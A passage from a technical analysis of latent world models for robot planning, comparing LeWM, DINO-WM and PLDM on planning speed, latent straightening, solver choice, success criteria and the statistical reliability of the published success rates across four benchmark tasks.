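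$$\kappa \le \kappa(B)^2 \left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(H-1)}$$

For five steps, the last factor is about 5 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 6,561 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. These values are upper limits, and real predictors are not linear, but the increase shows how quickly a curved latent space could make a plan hard to improve with gradients.

Wang and colleagues put a small trainable network on top of DINOv2's patches and planned with gradient descent, without replanning. Straightening raised success from 44% to 94% in a U-shaped maze, but only from 70% to 77% on Push-T, a gain about as large as the spread between test runs. In their comparison, CEM still succeeded more often than gradient descent but took substantially longer.

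LeWM's latent paths become fairly straight without any such penalty. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues found that the cosine between consecutive latent changes rose steadily during training and ended higher than PLDM's, although PLDM's loss has a term that encourages smooth paths. They suspect this is because SIGReg shapes the latents at each time step separately and doesn't constrain the path between them. The straighter paths may be why plain SGD did less badly with LeWM than with PLDM, but nobody has tested that directly.

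### How much straightening helps LeWM

Zhu and colleagues added the curvature penalty to LeWM at different weights $\lambda$ and planned with CEM. The table gives average success over three training runs for some of the weights they tried.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Two-Room | Push-T | Reacher | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain LeWM) | 90.0% | 94.7% | 82.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.001 | 90.0% | 95.3% | 82.7% | 77.0% |
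| 0.005 | 90.7% | 93.3% | 88.0% | 77.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.7% | 54.7% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 20.7% | 84.3% | 87.3% |

A strong straightening penalty helped in Two-Room and OGBench-Cube but ruined performance on Push-T. No single weight works well on every task, so anyone who adds the penalty has to tune it for each one, which takes away some of LeWM's simplicity.

Zhu and colleagues explain the split by measuring how far the predicted final latent moves when the actions change slightly. Straightening generally shrinks this movement, and a larger share of the remaining movement is toward or away from the goal. This can help CEM by reducing variation unrelated to the goal. But if the movement shrinks too much, good and bad plans have nearly the same cost. On Push-T, movement toward or away from the goal also shrank at $\lambda = 0.1$, even though its share grew.

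The size of the overall shrinkage doesn't predict the planning result by itself. The mean squared response of a single prediction to changes in the action fell by 83% on OGBench-Cube at $\lambda = 0.5$, where planning improved, and by 52% on Push-T at $\lambda = 0.1$, where planning collapsed. The penalty may hurt planning more on Push-T because the dot often has to change direction to push the block from another side, and the penalty discourages latents that record such turns.

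Straightening had mixed effects on DINO-WM too. In the same study, it raised CEM's success rate on Push-T from 42% to 66% but lowered the rate on OGBench-Cube from 86% to 74%. Zhu and colleagues trained these models for only two epochs with one random seed, so the 42% on Push-T is weak evidence of how well DINO-WM can perform.

### Whether CEM is still the right choice

Fu and Ning tested several solvers on plain and straightened versions of LeWM. They ran CEM with 128 samples per round instead of 300, and the gradient planner with 100 Adam steps.

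| World model and solver | Push-T | OGBench-Cube | Two-Room | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, CEM | 89.3% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| LeWM, Adam | 85.3% | 59.3% | 41.3% | 76.7% |
| Straightened LeWM, CEM | 86.7% | 73.3% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Straightened LeWM, Adam | 82.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 81.3% |

Straightening improved Adam's results on three of the four tasks, but it also helped CEM. Adam matched CEM only on Reacher. In Two-Room, Adam gained 24 points but still trailed CEM by 32. So for LeWM, straightening doesn't make gradients the better choice when success is the priority. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that straightening had broadly the same effects across five solvers, three based on sampling and two on gradients.

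Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), another sampling method, competes more closely with CEM. It averages all the candidate plans, giving more weight to those with better scores, whereas CEM keeps a fixed number of elites. With plain LeWM, MPPI did much worse than CEM on Push-T, at 64.0%, but better in Two-Room, at 92.0%. With Fu and Ning's training term, which matches changes in the latent to the directions of the actions, MPPI reached 79.3% on OGBench-Cube and CEM reached 76.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

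On OGBench-Cube, plain LeWM gained more from a better starting point for the search than from straightening. Fu and Ning trained a small network to imitate the recorded actions and used its suggestion, instead of zero, as CEM's first mean. Success rose from 63.3% to 90.0% on OGBench-Cube and from 76.7% to 93.3% in Two-Room, with gains of about three percentage points on Push-T and Reacher. These results suggest that with 128 samples CEM often failed to find good plans that the model would have scored well. However, the network needs recordings worth imitating. The OGBench-Cube and Two-Room data are suitable because they came from scripted controllers that head for a goal, but a data set of random movements would not be.

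*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) compares LeWM's search methods with GC-IDM, a learned planner that produces actions without testing candidates. On Push-T, CEM succeeded more often than GC-IDM in tests of 50 episodes (89.3% against 84.7%), but GC-IDM had the higher success rate in tests of 200. On the other three tasks, GC-IDM succeeded more often than every search method at both test sizes.

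## What the 48-fold speedup measures

Maes and colleagues measured how long each world model takes to find a plan and averaged the times over 50 runs. LeWM took 0.98 seconds and DINO-WM took 47. PLDM, the other model with a compact latent, was about as fast as LeWM.

PLDM's planning time shows that LeWM's speed comes from its compact latent, not its training method. The two models differ mainly in how they prevent collapse during training, which plays no part in planning because the planner only runs the trained predictor. A version of DINO-WM that kept only DINOv2's class token would probably be about as fast, because its predictor would also process one vector per frame.

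Shrinking the latent is enough to make planning fast. LeWM's achievement is that its fast plans still succeed, and the training method affects how often they do. On Push-T, PLDM succeeded less often than LeWM despite planning about as fast, and DINO-WM's success rate fell by about half when Zhou and colleagues replaced the patches with the class token.

### What the clock covered

Maes and colleagues ran the planning on a single NVIDIA L40S GPU. The two models appear to have run the same search with the same number of candidate plans, but DINO-WM needed more computation because each of its predictions takes far more arithmetic than one of LeWM's. Agenda Digitale mistakenly wrote that LeWM was 48 times faster on an equal computing budget. The mistake is understandable, because the chart of planning times is in the same figure, under the same heading about "fixed compute", as a separate experiment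 that did equalise the computation.

The number of search rounds in the timing test is unclear because Maes and colleagues don't name the task they timed. They describe 30 rounds on Push-T and 10 on the other tasks, and say only that planning time stays the same across environments for a fixed planning set-up. If both models ran the same number of rounds, the ratio of 48 holds either way, but the time per prediction depends on how many rounds they ran. The calculations below assume 30.

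Maes and colleagues also don't state whether the 0.98 seconds include encoding the current and goal images. The README for their code doesn't settle this, since it explains how to run the planning tests but mentions no timing script. It does list trained DINO-WM and PLDM models to download, so other researchers can repeat the measurement.

Encoding probably makes little difference. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter per token. LeWM's encoder has 5 million parameters and processes 257 tokens per image, which takes about 2.6 billion operations. Its predictor has 10 million parameters and processes 3 tokens, which takes about 60 million. Encoding one image therefore takes about as much computation as 43 predictions. A Push-T plan needs 45,000 predictions, so encoding the two images adds about 0.2%. Encoding both again in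 every round would add about 6%. For DINO-WM the share is smaller, because encoding an image takes no more computation than about one prediction.

### What one prediction costs

A graphics card can process the 300 candidate plans of a round in parallel, but it must compute the 5 steps of each plan one after another, because each predicted latent is the input for the next prediction. The 30 rounds must also run one after another. Planning therefore takes 30 × 5 = 150 consecutive batches of 300 predictions each.

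LeWM therefore takes about 6.5 milliseconds per batch (0.98 seconds / 150), and DINO-WM takes about 313 milliseconds. Each prediction takes 22 microseconds with LeWM and about 1 millisecond with DINO-WM. If the timed search had only 10 rounds, all four figures would be three times as high.

With three frames of history, DINO-WM's predictor does more than 196 times as much arithmetic as LeWorldModel's, because it processes 196 times as many tokens and has about twice as many parameters. The table counts two operations per parameter for each token. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, and including them would widen the gap.

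| | LeWM | DINO-WM | DINO-WM / LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per prediction | 3 | 588 | 196 |
| Operations per prediction | 60 million | 22 billion | about 370 |
| Operations per batch of 300 | 18 billion | 6.7 trillion | about 370 |
| Time per batch | 6.5 ms | 313 ms | 48 |
| Operations per second | 2.8 trillion | 21 trillion | about 8 |

LeWM does about 370 times less arithmetic than DINO-WM but is only 48 times faster, because it performs about 8 times fewer operations per second. An L40S can perform up to about 92 trillion single-precision operations per second. DINO-WM uses an estimated 23% of that capacity and LeWM an estimated 3%. At full capacity, the arithmetic in one LeWM batch would take 0.2 milliseconds, but the batch takes 6.5 milliseconds.

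### Why the speedup is 48 and not 200

The most likely reason is a fixed overhead that both models have on every batch. A graphics card runs a network as a long series of small programs, and each takes some time to start, however little data it processes. A LeWM batch contains 300 × 3 = 900 vectors, too few to use a large card's full capacity. A DINO-WM batch contains 176,400, so the starting time is a small share of the total. Maes and colleagues don't break down the planning time, so this explanation is an inference from their totals.

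A simple formula shows how large the fixed cost would have to be. Suppose that a batch takes

$$t = F + c\,n$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost, $n$ is the number of tokens per prediction and $c$ is the extra time for each token. LeWM gives $6.5 = F + 3c$ and DINO-WM gives $313 = F + 588c$. The solution is $c \approx 0.52$ milliseconds and $F \approx 5$ milliseconds. About three quarters of LeWM's planning time would then be fixed cost, which a still smaller latent could not reduce.

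Two measurements are just enough to calculate two unknowns, so they cannot also test the formula. It ignores the difference in parameters and the steeper growth of attention. But it gives a rough idea of how the speedup would change with the size of the search:

| Candidates per round | LeWM | DINO-WM | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 s | 5.4 s | about 7 |
| 300 (as timed) | 0.98 s | 47 s | 48 |
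| 3,000 | 3.1 s | 463 s | about 150 |

Trying ten times as many plans would take LeWM about three times as long and DINO-WM nearly ten times as long. The larger search would be useful for a robot with many joints, whose possible plans are hard to cover with 300 samples. LeWM has much less of an advantage when the search is small.

The speedup also depends on the length of the history. With one frame of history, which both models use for moving between two rooms, DINO-WM's predictor processes 196 tokens instead of 588. The formula then gives about 16 seconds per plan against 0.8 for LeWM, so the speedup would be about 20. The 48-fold figure applies to one search on one card, so the "up to" in the LeWM paper's abstract is accurate.

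Better engineering could raise or lower the speedup. Lower-precision arithmetic would mostly help DINO-WM, because arithmetic takes up most of its time, while combining many small programs into a few larger ones would mostly help LeWM. A weaker card, such as one small enough for a robot to carry, would slow DINO-WM more than LeWM if the fixed cost stayed the same.

### DINO-WM's own timing from 2024

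Zhou and colleagues published a planning time of 53.0 seconds for DINO-WM, measured on an NVIDIA A6000, an older card than the L40S. Their search ran 10 rounds of 100 candidates each. At 5 steps per plan, that makes 5,000 predictions, a ninth of the 45,000 in a Push-T plan with LeWM's settings. Because the search was so much smaller, their result doesn't confirm the 47 seconds.

The 53.0 seconds also don't fit the other times that Zhou and colleagues report. One prediction for a batch of 32 took 0.014 seconds. At that rate, 5,000 predictions should take

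$$\frac{5000}{32} \times 0.014 \approx 2.2 \text{ seconds}$$

The other 51 seconds could come from a longer planning horizon, which Zhou and colleagues don't state, but it would have to be about 120 predicted steps. That seems unlikely, because their own Push-T tests used goals reachable within 25 simulator steps, or five predictions. The figure might instead cover a whole episode with repeated replanning, though that would require about 24 plans. Or it might include steps in the simulator, which took 3.0 seconds each. Seventeen of those would take 51 seconds, but the match is only suggestive.

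The batch time is the better check on DINO-WM's 47-second planning time. It works out to 0.44 milliseconds per prediction, less than half of what Maes and colleagues' figures imply for DINO-WM on a newer card. At that rate, 45,000 predictions would take about 20 seconds, and LeWM would be 20 times faster than DINO-WM instead of 48 times.

However, Zhou and colleagues may have timed a prediction with one frame of history. They used one frame in some environments and three in others. With three frames, the A6000 would have needed to perform about 51 trillion operations per second, more than its single-precision peak of about 39 trillion, compared with only 17 trillion for one frame. One frame is therefore more likely, unless the test used a faster, lower-precision mode. If they did use one frame, a prediction with three would take about three times as long, or 1.3 milliseconds, and 45,000 predictions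 would take about 59 seconds on the A6000.

On this reading, 47 seconds on the L40S is believable, though a little slow for a card with more than twice the peak speed. The 53.0 seconds remain unexplained, because even at 1.3 milliseconds each, 5,000 predictions take less than 7 seconds. Dividing 53.0 by 0.98 would not give a reliable speedup for LeWM, since the two figures probably don't cover the same work.

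Zhou and colleagues presented their times as evidence that DINO-WM is fast compared with searching with the simulator itself. In tasks with ropes and particles, each simulator step takes several seconds. At 3.0 seconds a step, 5,000 steps one after another would take more than four hours, compared with 53 seconds for DINO-WM. Those 53 seconds became slow only when researchers wanted to use the model to control a robot.

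### What real time would require

The agent carries out 25 simulator steps per plan, so planning takes an average of about 0.04 seconds per step with LeWM and about 1.9 seconds with DINO-WM. LeWM's planner delivers all 25 actions together after 0.98 seconds, so the 0.04-second average doesn't imply real-time control.

A robot that takes 10 steps per second would carry out each plan in 2.5 seconds. If it stood still while planning, it would wait about 1 second after each plan with LeWM and move 72% of the time. With DINO-WM, it would wait 47 seconds and move 5% of the time.

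The robot could avoid the pauses by computing the next plan while it carries out the current one. The planner would then have to start from the latent that the model predicts for the end of the current plan, because the robot wouldn't have reached that point yet. Computing that latent takes only five extra predictions, but any error in it would affect the new plan from the start.

The robot can move continuously only if the next plan is ready before the current one runs out. The table shows the robot's maximum possible pace for each number of steps it takes before switching to a new plan.

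| Steps carried out per plan | LeWM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 steps per second | 1 step every 1.9 seconds |
| 5 | 5 steps per second | 1 step every 9.4 seconds |
| 1 | 1 step per second | 1 step every 47 seconds |

LeWM can keep up with a robot that takes 10 steps per second only if the robot carries out at least 10 of the 25 steps in each plan before replanning. The first row describes the set-up that Maes and colleagues tested. The other rows describe an agent that replans more often, as a robot must when objects slip or people walk past. Frequent replanning also needs a cost function that still works when the agent completes only part of each plan, and LeWM failed a small test of this.

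Reaction time is another limit. If the planner runs continuously and something unexpected happens just after it captures an image of the scene, the plan in progress can't account for the event. The next plan is ready almost two planning times after the event, which is about 2 seconds for LeWM and more than a minute and a half for DINO-WM. A 2-second delay may be acceptable for stacking boxes but not for catching a falling one.

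All of these figures are for an L40S, a data-centre GPU that draws up to 350 watts. A mobile robot would have to carry a smaller processor or send its images to a server and wait for the answer.

### The same amount of computation

Maes and colleagues also compared success rates when both models could perform the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs). On Push-T, LeWM reached the goal in 90% of episodes and DINO-WM in 13%. On OGBench-Cube, the rates were 74% and 48%.

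On OGBench-Cube, DINO-WM does slightly better than LeWM when both can run their full search, but falls 26 points behind with equal computation. DINO-WM's predictor and latents are the same in both tests, so the difference is in how thoroughly the planner can search with them.

Maes and colleagues don't state the size of the budget or how they chose it. Their caption refers to an appendix on planning, which lists the usual search settings and the GPU but no number of operations. The budget must have been far smaller than DINO-WM's full search requires, or DINO-WM would not have done so badly on Push-T. LeWM's 90% is also 6 points below its usual 96%, so LeWM may have searched less than usual too, although a difference of three episodes in 50 could be chance.

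Such a limit can be severe. If the budget had been exactly one full LeWM search on Push-T, LeWM could have tried 9,000 candidate plans. Each DINO-WM prediction takes about 370 times as many operations, so the same budget would have allowed DINO-WM only about 24 plans, fewer than the 30 elites that CEM normally keeps in a single round. The planner would have had to choose among those few random plans, and even a perfect world model would not have helped much if none of them came near the goal.

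An equal time limit would put DINO-WM at much less of a disadvantage than an equal limit on operations, because DINO-WM performs about 8 times as many operations per second as LeWM on the same card. The table compares three ways of making the test equal, with LeWM running its full Push-T search each time.

| What is equal | Candidate plans with LeWM | Candidate plans with DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Search settings | 9,000 | 9,000 |
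| Planning time (0.98 seconds) | 9,000 | about 190 |
| Arithmetic operations | 9,000 | about 24 |

These are estimates, and the experiment may have used a different budget, but they show that "equal compute" can mean very different things. The middle row is closest to a practical test, because a robot has a particular GPU and a limited time to decide. Counting operations penalises DINO-WM for the amount of arithmetic it does but ignores that LeWM leaves most of the GPU idle.

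Any fixed limit on computation puts a model with slower predictions at a disadvantage, which is partly fair. If a robot has one second to plan, a model that can evaluate only 190 plans in that time is less useful. The experiment supports choosing LeWM when computation is scarce, but it doesn't show that LeWM's predictions are better, because the planner can't use most of what DINO-WM can predict within the limit.

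The comparison also tests only one budget. With the full search, DINO-WM succeeds more often than LeWM on OGBench-Cube, so its success rate must rise from 48% and pass LeWM's at some larger budget. Knowing the budget at which the two models succeed equally often would be more useful to someone choosing between them than the results at either end of the range. Finding it would take the same test at perhaps five or six budgets.

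CEM's settings should also change with the budget, because a planner limited to 24 or 190 candidates should not divide them in the same way as one with 9,000. It might use fewer rounds, keep fewer elites, or start from a better first guess than zero, such as the learned guess that helped LeWM so much on OGBench-Cube in Fu and Ning's tests. If a learned guess helped DINO-WM similarly, its performance could drop much less under a tight budget. A fair test would tune the search for each model at each budget.

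### Cheaper ways to plan with patches

The 47 seconds are a fair reference for planning with DINO-WM as Zhou and colleagues published it, using the search that Maes and colleagues used. Planning with patch vectors doesn't have to take that long, because researchers can reduce the computation for each prediction or make fewer predictions.

DDP-WM takes the first approach and gets a roughly ninefold speedup by concentrating on the parts of the scene that change. In Push-T, most of the 196 patches show an empty surface that looks the same from one frame to the next, so predicting each of them in full wastes computation. If the ninefold speedup carried over to Maes and colleagues' set-up, a plan would take about 5 seconds, and LeWM's speed advantage would shrink from 48-fold to about fivefold.

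The planner could also drop some of the patches before the search starts. Dropping half of them should reduce the time to about 24 seconds, according to the formula that adds a fixed time to a time per token. However, the planner might drop a patch that contains an edge of the block. Choosing patches at random spreads this risk, while choosing them by how much they change should keep the relevant ones but requires an extra calculation.

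A compact tokenizer would instead compress the whole grid into a few vectors. Merging each square of four neighbouring patches gives 49 vectors per frame and a planning time of about 12 seconds. With 16 vectors, planning would take about 4.5 seconds. Both counts fall between LeWM's single vector and DINO-WM's 196. Compression can discard information the planner needs, as it did with DINOv2's class token, but a tokenizer trained on recordings of the task might keep much more of it.

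The second approach, making fewer predictions, requires no change to the model. Zhou and colleagues timed a search with 100 candidates and 10 rounds, and describe planning at these settings as feasible without a loss of accuracy. On the L40S, this search would take DINO-WM about 5 seconds. Maes and colleagues write that their planning set-up follows the DINO-WM paper, but their search uses nine times as many predictions, which makes DINO-WM look especially slow.

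Gradient planning can also reduce the number of predictions. After Agrawal and colleagues changed how they trained the world model, gradient planning matched CEM in a tenth of the time. The same reduction would cut a planning time of 47 seconds to just under 5.

| Change to DINO-WM's planning | Estimated time per plan |
|---|---|
| None | 47 s |
| Half of the patches | 24 s |
| 49 merged vectors per frame | 12 s |
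| Ninefold speedup, as reported for DDP-WM | 5 s |
| 100 candidates and 10 rounds | 5 s |
| Gradient planning in a tenth of the time | 5 s |
| 16 vectors per frame | 4.5 s |

The times in every row after the first are projections for Maes and colleagues' hardware, each based on a result or a formula. Only new measurements could confirm them, and each change may also affect how often the plans succeed.

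Reducing the compute per prediction narrows the gap with LeWM, because LeWM's predictions already take very little, whereas a smaller search speeds up both models. With 100 candidates and 10 rounds, LeWM would need about 0.3 seconds, so it would still be about 20 times faster than DINO-WM.

The savings might also combine. In the best case, a model that needs a ninth of the compute for its predictions, paired with a search a ninth of the size, would plan in about 0.6 seconds, faster than LeWM's published time. In practice, the fixed overhead per batch would take up a larger share of that time as the arithmetic shrank, and LeWM could use the smaller search too. But a patch-based planner could still become fast enough for slow tasks, and it would keep the pretrained encoder that DINO-WM can reuse in a new environment.

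## The four tasks and the success rates

Across the four tasks, LeWM reached the goal in an average of 85.8% of test episodes and DINO-WM in 84.8%. These averages hide larger differences on individual tasks. LeWM led by 22 percentage points on Push-T and 7 on Reacher, while DINO-WM led by 13 on Two-Room and 12 on OGBench-Cube. The importance of these gaps depends on how success was defined and how many episodes were tested.

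### What counts as success

Maes and colleagues reused the Push-T recordings from the DINO-WM paper and used new ones for the other three tasks.

| Task | Recorded episodes | Average length | What produced the actions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 10,000 | 92 steps | A simple program, with noise, that heads for the door and then for the target | The dot is within 16 units of the goal |
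| Reacher | 10,000 | 200 steps | A policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning method | Both joints match the target |
| Push-T | 20,000 | 196 steps | Expert demonstrations | The dot and the block both match the target |
| OGBench-Cube | 10,000 | 200 steps | The benchmark's own scripted controller | The cube's centre is within 4 cm of the target |

Push-T has the most demanding criterion. Zhou and colleagues require both the block and the dot to end up in the right place, so a run fails if the block reaches its goal but the dot stops on the wrong side of it. The green T drawn on the surface is the target in the original benchmark, but here it is only a fixed landmark, and the goal can be anywhere.

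Reacher is also harder here than in its usual version, where only the tip of the arm has to reach a point. A two-joint arm can usually reach the same point with its elbow bent either way, but only one of those poses counts here. Maes and colleagues describe success as "perfect alignment", which for continuous angles must mean alignment within some tolerance, but they don't state the tolerance. Its size can affect a comparison. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested Reacher at 0.1 and 0.05 radians, or about 6 and 3 degrees, and counted an episode as solved the first time the arm came that close. The best planners were within a few points of each other at 0.1 radians, but at 0.05 the strongest planner was 15 points ahead of the next best when both used LeWM.

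OGBench-Cube has the most lenient success criterion of the four tasks. According to *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026), an attempt succeeds as soon as the cube is within 4 cm of the target, regardless of the cube's orientation or the arm's final position. An arm that knocks the cube through the target area therefore succeeds. The same paper adds a stricter version, in which the cube must stay within 3 cm and 15 degrees of the target for three steps in a row.

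### Goals 25 steps away

The start and goal of each test come from the same recorded episode, 25 steps apart, and the agent has 50 steps to reach the goal.

Copies of the LeWM paper differ on whether this applies to Two-Room. One sets the goal 25 steps ahead and allows 50 steps, as for the other tasks. Another sets it 100 steps ahead and allows 150, as Singh (2026) points out in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*. Singh, an independent researcher, ran the released LeWM both ways. It reached 42 of 50 goals in the short test and 7 of 50 in the long one, so the published rate of 87% almost certainly comes from the short test.

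This set-up makes planning easier. Every goal is reachable because the recorded agent reached it, and one plan is always long enough, so the planner never has to determine how far ahead to plan. The start and goal images also come from the training data, so a model may have to reproduce a stretch of movement it was trained on.

Many goals are also close to the start. An average Two-Room episode lasts 92 steps, so a 25-step stretch of it may begin and end in the same room, and the agent then doesn't need the door. On OGBench-Cube, the arm may spend the whole stretch approaching the cube. The cube is then in the same place in the start and goal images, so the agent succeeds if it does nothing. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) describes a similar problem in a maze. In recordings of random movement, the agent often got stuck in a corner, so the start and goal were close together,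 which inflated the success rate.

An agent that acts at random shows how large this effect is. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, tested one on all four tasks with the same 25 and 50 steps:

| | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with random actions | 25.2% | 10.8% | 2.4% | 46.0% |

Random actions solve nearly half of the OGBench-Cube episodes and almost none on Push-T. A 74% success rate on OGBench-Cube is therefore much less impressive than 74% on Push-T. A rough correction is to look only at the episodes that random actions don't solve. If $p$ is a model's success rate and $r$ is the random rate, and the model also solves everything that random actions solve, its rate on the remaining episodes is

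$$\frac{p - r}{1 - r}$$

Correcting with $r = 0.46$ lowers LeWM's success rate on OGBench-Cube from 74% to 52% and DINO-WM's from 86% to 74%. DINO-WM's lead grows from 12 points to 22, which equals LeWM's uncorrected lead on Push-T.

### The published success rates

| | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | OGBench-Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% | 79.5% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% | 84.8% |
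| LeWM | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% | 85.8% |

Maes and colleagues published these results as a bar chart, and Gao and Xu gave the numbers when they compared their faster variant with LeWM. The numbers fit what Maes and colleagues write about the chart, including LeWM's 18-point lead over PLDM on Push-T. Singh also reads the chart as showing about 87% for LeWM in Two-Room and 97 to 100% for the other models.

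Maes and colleagues describe LeWM's results more favorably than the numbers in their chart warrant. They write that LeWM "consistently outperforms" the other two models on Push-T and Reacher, and that DINO-WM "slightly outperforms" LeWM on OGBench-Cube. But DINO-WM's 12-point lead on OGBench-Cube is larger than LeWM's 7-point lead on Reacher.

The chart also includes the three policies in the comparison. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) simply imitates recorded actions. It trains a network $\pi$ to output the recorded action $a_t$ from the current scene $s_t$ and the goal $g$, by minimising $\lVert \pi(s_t, g) - a_t \rVert^2$.

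The other two, GCIVL and GCIQL, first learn a value $V(s, g)$, an estimate of how promising a scene is for reaching the goal. Both fit it with a lopsided squared error,

$$L_\tau(u) = \lvert \tau - \mathbb{1}(u < 0) \rvert \, u^2$$

where $u$ is the target minus the estimate. When $\tau$ is above 0.5, an estimate that is too low costs more than one that is too high. The value then leans toward the better outcomes in the recordings, without the method ever having to judge actions that nobody recorded. GCIQL also learns a separate score for each action, while GCIVL does without one. Both then imitate the recordings as GCBC does, but give more weight to actions that led to a more promising scene than expected.

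All three policies receive DINOv2's patch vectors, the same frozen features that DINO-WM uses. Maes and colleagues report the policies' success rates only in the chart and don't discuss them in the text. They deserve discussion, because a policy needs no search and can act far faster than LeWM. Imitation should also handle these goals well, since they are taken from 25 steps later in a recording. The learned planner GC-IDM beat every search method on three of these tasks, which suggests that LeWM's 0.98-second search is not always the best use of its latents.

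### How many episodes lie behind each rate

In a test of 50 episodes, each episode counts for 2 percentage points, so the success rate is always an even number. Four of the published rates (97%, 87%, 79% and 65%) are odd numbers, so they must come from more episodes or from an average over several tests.

The odd percentages in the chart most likely come from three tests of 50 episodes each. Maes and colleagues report a separate Push-T comparison in which they trained each model three times and tested every version on the same 50 episodes. LeWM's 96% and PLDM's 78% are the same there as in the chart. With 150 results, 130 successes would be 86.7%, which rounds to 87%, and the other odd rates work the same way. Gao and Xu's results also suggest this. They used LeWM's random seed, which fixes the choice of test episodes, and every rate they measured themselves is even, as single tests of 50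 would produce. However, Maes and colleagues don't state the number of episodes behind the chart, so 100 per rate is also possible.

Testing three versions of a model on the same 50 episodes gives less information than testing one on 150 different episodes. If those 50 happen to be easy, they are easy for all three versions. A cautious approach is to treat each rate as the result of 50 independent episodes. The difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, measured in standard errors, is then

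$$\frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{50} + \dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{50}}}$$

If two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference of 2 or more standard errors about one time in twenty.

| Task | Higher rate | Difference | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | LeWM | 22 points | 3.2 |
| Two-Room | DINO-WM | 13 points | 2.7 |
| OGBench-Cube | DINO-WM | 12 points | 1.5 |
| Reacher | LeWM | 7 points | 0.9 |
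| Average of all four | LeWM | 1 point | 0.3 |

The published rates alone support only two leads, LeWM's on Push-T and DINO-WM's in Two-Room. The formula is less reliable when one of the rates is 100%, but an exact test also supports the Two-Room lead, with a p-value between about 0.01 and 0.03. Chance could easily explain the gaps on Reacher and OGBench-Cube, as well as LeWM's one-point lead on average.

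This calculation is probably too cautious in one respect. If both models were tested on the same episodes, a paired test could count how often one succeeded where the other failed, which removes the effect of drawing easy or hard episodes. Singh compared the released LeWM with his own version on the same 50 Two-Room episodes, and they reached 42 and 47 goals. The formula above gives that difference a probability of about 0.11. But his model's three failures were all among the released model's eight, so it succeeded in five episodes where the released model failed and never failed where the released model succeeded. The paired probability is 0.06. A paired test of LeWM against DINO-WM would need the outcome of every episode, and Maes and colleagues published only the totals.

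### What other groups found

Gao and Xu repeated the LeWM tests with seven random seeds instead of one. LeWM's average success rate fell from 85.8% to 81.2%. Their own model fell by almost the same amount, from 90.5% to 85.7%, which suggests that the original seed selected easier episodes. They didn't rerun DINO-WM, and the easier episodes may have raised its score too, so comparing its old 84.8% with LeWM's new 81.2% doesn't show that DINO-WM is better.

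Oberweger and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology tested both models. They used the released LeWM and trained their own DINO-WM on the same recordings, giving it only images as observations. They ran each model on the same ten sets of 50 episodes per task, using the search settings from LeWM's released code.

| | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | OGBench-Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
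| LeWM, rerun | 85.6% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 69.8% | 81.0% |
| DINO-WM, rerun | 99.8% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| LeWM's lead in the rerun | −14.2 | +5.0 | +10.4 | −8.8 | −1.9 |
| LeWM's lead as published | −13 | +7 | +22 | −12 | +1.0 |

LeWM again leads on the two tasks where Maes and colleagues reported it ahead, and trails on the other two. With 500 episodes per rate, the differences are also more certain, at 9.0 standard errors in Two-Room, 4.2 on Push-T, 3.2 on OGBench-Cube and 2.0 on Reacher. The standard errors account only for the random choice of episodes, because Oberweger and colleagues tested one trained version of each model. Another training run could change the rates.

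The average now favours DINO-WM by 1.9 points, or about 1.6 standard errors. Neither average is good evidence that one model is better overall. The averages also depend on which tasks are included, and adding a second pushing task or a second room task would shift them toward one model or the other.

LeWM's average of 81.0% is almost exactly what Gao and Xu found with seven seeds, so its success rate on these tasks can fairly be summarized as about 81%, not 86%. However, the three plain LeWMs that Zhu and colleagues trained for their study of straightening averaged 85.9%. Zhu and colleagues may have tested on the original, easier episodes.

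In an independent timing from the same rerun, LeWM took 0.48 seconds per plan and DINO-WM took 61.6 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer card. Both used 300 candidates and 30 rounds. LeWM was therefore 128 times faster, compared with 48 times faster in the original test on an L40S. The speed advantage of a compact latent is at least as well supported as any of the success rates.

A compact latent also doesn't have to lower the success rate. Delta-JEPA, another model with one vector per frame, prevents collapse by requiring that the actions can be recovered from the change in the latent. When Oberweger and colleagues retrained it, it averaged 90.1% success, matched DINO-WM in Two-Room and beat it on the other three tasks, and planned in 0.51 seconds.

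Two other groups also tested some of the tasks. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) trained each model twice and tested each version on six sets of 100 episodes. With CEM, at the compute level where both models did best, LeWM succeeded in 82.3% of Reacher episodes and DINO-WM in 77.2%. On OGBench-Cube, LeWM reached 67.6% and DINO-WM 73.4%. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports Two-Room success rates of 84.0% for LeWM and 93.3% for PLDM, close to the published 87% and 97%.

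Singh rebuilt LeWM from the paper and the code instead of rerunning the training script. He trained four versions on rented GPUs for about six dollars each and ran every test on a laptop. His best version reached 94% of the Two-Room goals, which is not clearly better than the released model's 84% on the same episodes. His work shows that someone outside the original group can reproduce the published method cheaply.

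Singh needed several attempts because the released configuration files leave out four details of how to prepare the data. The most important is that LeWM uses every fifth frame and needs all five actions in between, whereas Singh's first versions received only one of them. The movement implied by that one action was off by about twice the distance the dot moved, so the predictor could not learn properly. This is worth checking first if a reimplementation of LeWM gives poor results.

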